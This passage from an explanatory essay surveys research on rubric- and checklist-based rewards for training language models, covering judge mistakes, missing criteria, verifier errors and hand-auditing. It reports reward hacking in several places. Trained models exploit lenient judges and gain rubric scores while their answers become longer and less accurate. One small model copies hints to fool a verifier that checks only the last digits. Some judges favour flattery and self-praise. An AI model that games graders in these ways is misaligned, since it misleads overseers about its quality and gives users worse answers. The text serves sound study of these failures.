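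Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to everyday requests in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. For each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model looked at several answers of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and wrote a checklist. It then graded answers on each item, with help from a program for items that code could check exactly, such as how often a letter appears. The researchers used the scores to build preference pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them.

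Training with checklists raised the model's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with overall scores from the same judge, without a checklist, lowered the original score to 76.1%. Checklist training was also the only method in the comparison that improved results on all five benchmarks, although one specialised reward model did much better on AlpacaEval.

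Large developers now mix these methods. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage that sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. For the larger model, Super, NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher" for conversation. Its reward was the average of several rubric scores, and its training included practice in abstaining. The final model learned from this teacher and from teachers for agent work, reasoning and vision. In the first round, 20% of the prompts went to the alignment teacher and 60% to the agent and reasoning teachers.

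This is the best evidence so far that a developer with enough resources will deliberately train abstention, which none of the four open mixes compared earlier did. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Super has a non-hallucination rate of 70%, which falls when a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. DeepSeek's V4 Flash answers more questions correctly (45% against 26%), but its non-hallucination rate is only 4%. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because NVIDIA's earlier and larger Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78% and there is no version of Super without the abstention training to compare it with.

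Rubrics can also improve the scoring of tasks that already have a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Mistakes by the judge

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric lacks one. If the judge credits the confident reply with naming three conditions when it names only one, the reply's score under the original rubric doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. A better judge would correct this mistake.

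Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

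Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied, and counted how many of those judgements all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| New credits the whole panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
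| New credits the whole panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | peaks at 0.293, then falls | still rising at 0.316 |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini looked fairly reliable on medical answers written before training. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the criteria that GPT-4o-mini graded too generously.

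The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit when only part of a criterion was met, credited something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other weaknesses that training can exploit, including a judge's tendency to favour flattery, long answers and answers that praise themselves. Some developers guard against such weaknesses in the judge's instructions. Mehta and Chen, for example, instructed their judge not to treat a reply's claim to have met a criterion as evidence that it had.

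### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it receives. A reply could meet all four positive criteria in the daughter's original rubric, then add that slightly low haemoglobin is normal at 70 and can wait until next year. It would score 1.0, higher than the frank reply's 0.80, because no criterion covers false reassurance.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical model trained with their better judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

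The content of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% of the weight depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria for including things that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

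The original problem recurs on a smaller scale within the rubric. Just as developers fill a training mix with tasks that are easy to score, rubric writers fill a rubric with criteria that are easy to list and check. A writer can name the four things a good reply to the daughter should contain, but the false or misleading statements it might contain are practically unlimited, and a judge needs medical knowledge to recognise them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the rubric covers more attributes than a single verifier but still omits some, and training can sacrifice the omitted attributes to improve the included ones.

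Negative criteria are hard to write in advance, so adding more of them is not an easy fix. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all of their negative criteria in one experiment, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the model that wrote the criteria was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter.

A general criterion such as "contains nothing false or irrelevant" covers far more than a specific one. Viswanathan and colleagues added a general criterion to every checklist after early runs in which models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. It required the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material and in a suitable tone, and it carried the maximum weight. But a general criterion brings back the difficulty that rubrics were supposed to remove, since the judge has to work out what counts as false or irrelevant. Developers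 therefore have to choose between specific criteria that leave gaps and general ones that a judge may apply badly.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring answers on a random subset of a rubric's criteria at each step, so that a model can't rely on one template that satisfies them all. This may make the rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any criteria the rubric lacks.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, and the link between the rubrics' contents and the drop in quality is only a correlation. The panel's preferences without a rubric are themselves automatic scores, and no doctor compared the two models' answers. A daughter worried about her father might also want a longer answer than the panel favoured, but she would not want a less accurate one.

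Errors in a rubric can also hide real progress. Mehta and Chen had AI systems audit the expert-written rubrics for GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about documents, and the systems flagged 49 criteria as broken. With those removed and 27 others regraded under clearer instructions, the measured improvement from training rose from 13.8 points to 18.6.

### How much error training can tolerate

Better judges cost more, so developers need to know how many mistakes they can accept. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions. They selected 12 judges from 52 candidates and had three expensive models grade the results.

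Cheap judges did well. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, whose weights are public, finished on average one point behind the best result and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the expensive graders. At those rates, grading a training run of 96,000 answers would cost about $43 with Gemma or $12,800 with Opus. However, the researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer with other data might not choose as well.

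A judge's agreement with the expensive graders did not reliably predict which judge would train the best model. On HealthBench, GPT-oss-20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model Grok trained. A judge could also be too weak to help, as when LFM2 24B left the smallest Qwen model well below its starting score.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for coding agents in *Before the Rollout Ends*. They trained an agent with rubric scores for unfinished attempts at software repairs. When two attempts had different test results, the better one received the higher rubric score only about 60 to 65% of the time. Yet the agent solved 51.6% of the test problems, slightly more than the 49.7% solved by an agent trained on completed attempts and their test results. The tests still influenced the reward indirectly,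 because a stronger model had written the rubrics by comparing earlier attempts that passed with ones that failed.

Training can still work when a verifier makes many random errors. If the verifier gives the wrong mark with probability $e$, a correct answer scores $1-e$ on average and a wrong one scores $e$, a difference of $1-2e$. With 20% errors the difference is still 0.6, so training keeps pushing in the right direction, but less strongly.

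The calculation fails if the verifier always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme example. A small model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full marks. The researchers first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% were wrong in ways the verifier would reject. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

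The distinction between random and systematic errors therefore explains much of the disagreement, but Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that it needs refining. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that always accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem. Every run had the same number of these systematic errors, but the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer varied.

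| | Wrong share of accepted answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | – |
| A different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97% |
| The same wrong answer for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84% |

A wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem is rejected on the other 63. Because the network uses the same weights for all of them, those rejections also make the answer less likely on the problem that rewards it. If every problem rewards the same wrong answer, no rejections make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the result. The 16% is an average of ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56%. The outcome also depended on the size of the training steps, but the pattern held in nearly every setting they tried.

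The most dangerous errors are those that reward the same habit across many prompts. Scoring "I don't know" as a failure does this, and so can leaving out a criterion. If thousands of rubrics lack a penalty for false statements, training can reward carelessness thousands of times, however accurate the judge is.

Plesner and colleagues could not have detected that second problem. Their expensive graders also used rubrics, so the results left out anything the rubrics did. They also ran no dedicated test for answers that exploit a judge. Their experiments show that an inexpensive judge can raise a model's rubric score almost as much as the best judge they tried. The experiments do not show whether the answers improve in ways the rubric leaves out, and on that question the findings of Mahmoud and colleagues are less reassuring.

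### Checking a sample by hand

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot, in general, find wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. The proof compares two cases with the same verifier, which accepts only correct answers in the first case but some wrong ones in the second. Training uses only the verifier's marks, so it proceeds identically in both cases and leaves identical records. No analysis of those records can tell the cases apart, even one that includes the model's internal probabilities.

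Extra information can help training distinguish correct accepted answers from wrong ones. In one proposed correction, auditors check some of the accepted answers and mark the wrong ones. The algorithm works out which change to the weights would make those wrong answers less likely, then removes the part of that change that would alter the total share of accepted answers. Because that total stays the same, any fall in the share of wrong answers is matched by an equal rise in the share of correct ones. In the digit task, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 97.2% when auditors checked every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter. However, the auditors' labels were always right, and doctors' judgements about medical advice would not be.

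Having doctors check a quarter of the answers would also be expensive. If a doctor needs five minutes per answer and costs $150 an hour, checking a quarter of the 96,000 answers in a training run would take 2,000 hours and cost $300,000, compared with $43 for Gemma to grade all of them. Checking 1% would take 80 hours and cost $12,000, about as much as having Claude Opus 4.6 grade the whole run, but Moya and colleagues did not test a share that small.

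Finding a fault costs much less than correcting it answer by answer. A random sample of 300 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault found in 1% of replies ($1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$). At the same rates, reviewing the sample would take 25 hours of a doctor's time and cost $3,750. The developer could then add the missing criterion to every rubric that needs it. Small samples are also most likely to include widespread faults, which Li and colleagues found most harmful. In their experiments, two fixes that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on which errors they removed.

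Random sampling tends to miss rare situations. If one prompt in a thousand resembles the daughter's, a sample of 300 will probably contain none. The developer would have to collect such cases on purpose, so somebody must already suspect they are a problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a less resource-intensive warning sign for one kind of failure. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became when the rubric was hidden. During healthy training this gap shrinks, as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. This doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, because the rubric's text contains information that the judge's marks do not. But measuring the gap doesn't reveal criteria missing from the rubric.

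### Effects that take months to appear

Some of a reply's important effects appear only after the user has read it. A judge or a doctor can tell from the reply whether the advice to the daughter is sound, but not whether she followed it or whether she will still question a model's answers after relying on them for a year. Thumbs-up ratings, as in the GPT-4o episode, come too early to show either.

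A developer could measure these effects by giving two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and following them for six months. This would be a good test of a finished product, but it is almost useless as a training signal because it yields one comparison between two versions, whereas the training run described above uses 96,000 separate scores. It also would not show which of the hundreds of replies each person received made the difference.

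To train on such outcomes, the developer would need a reward model that predicts them from a single reply. That prediction would be another surrogate endpoint, and checking it for each new version of the model would take another six months.
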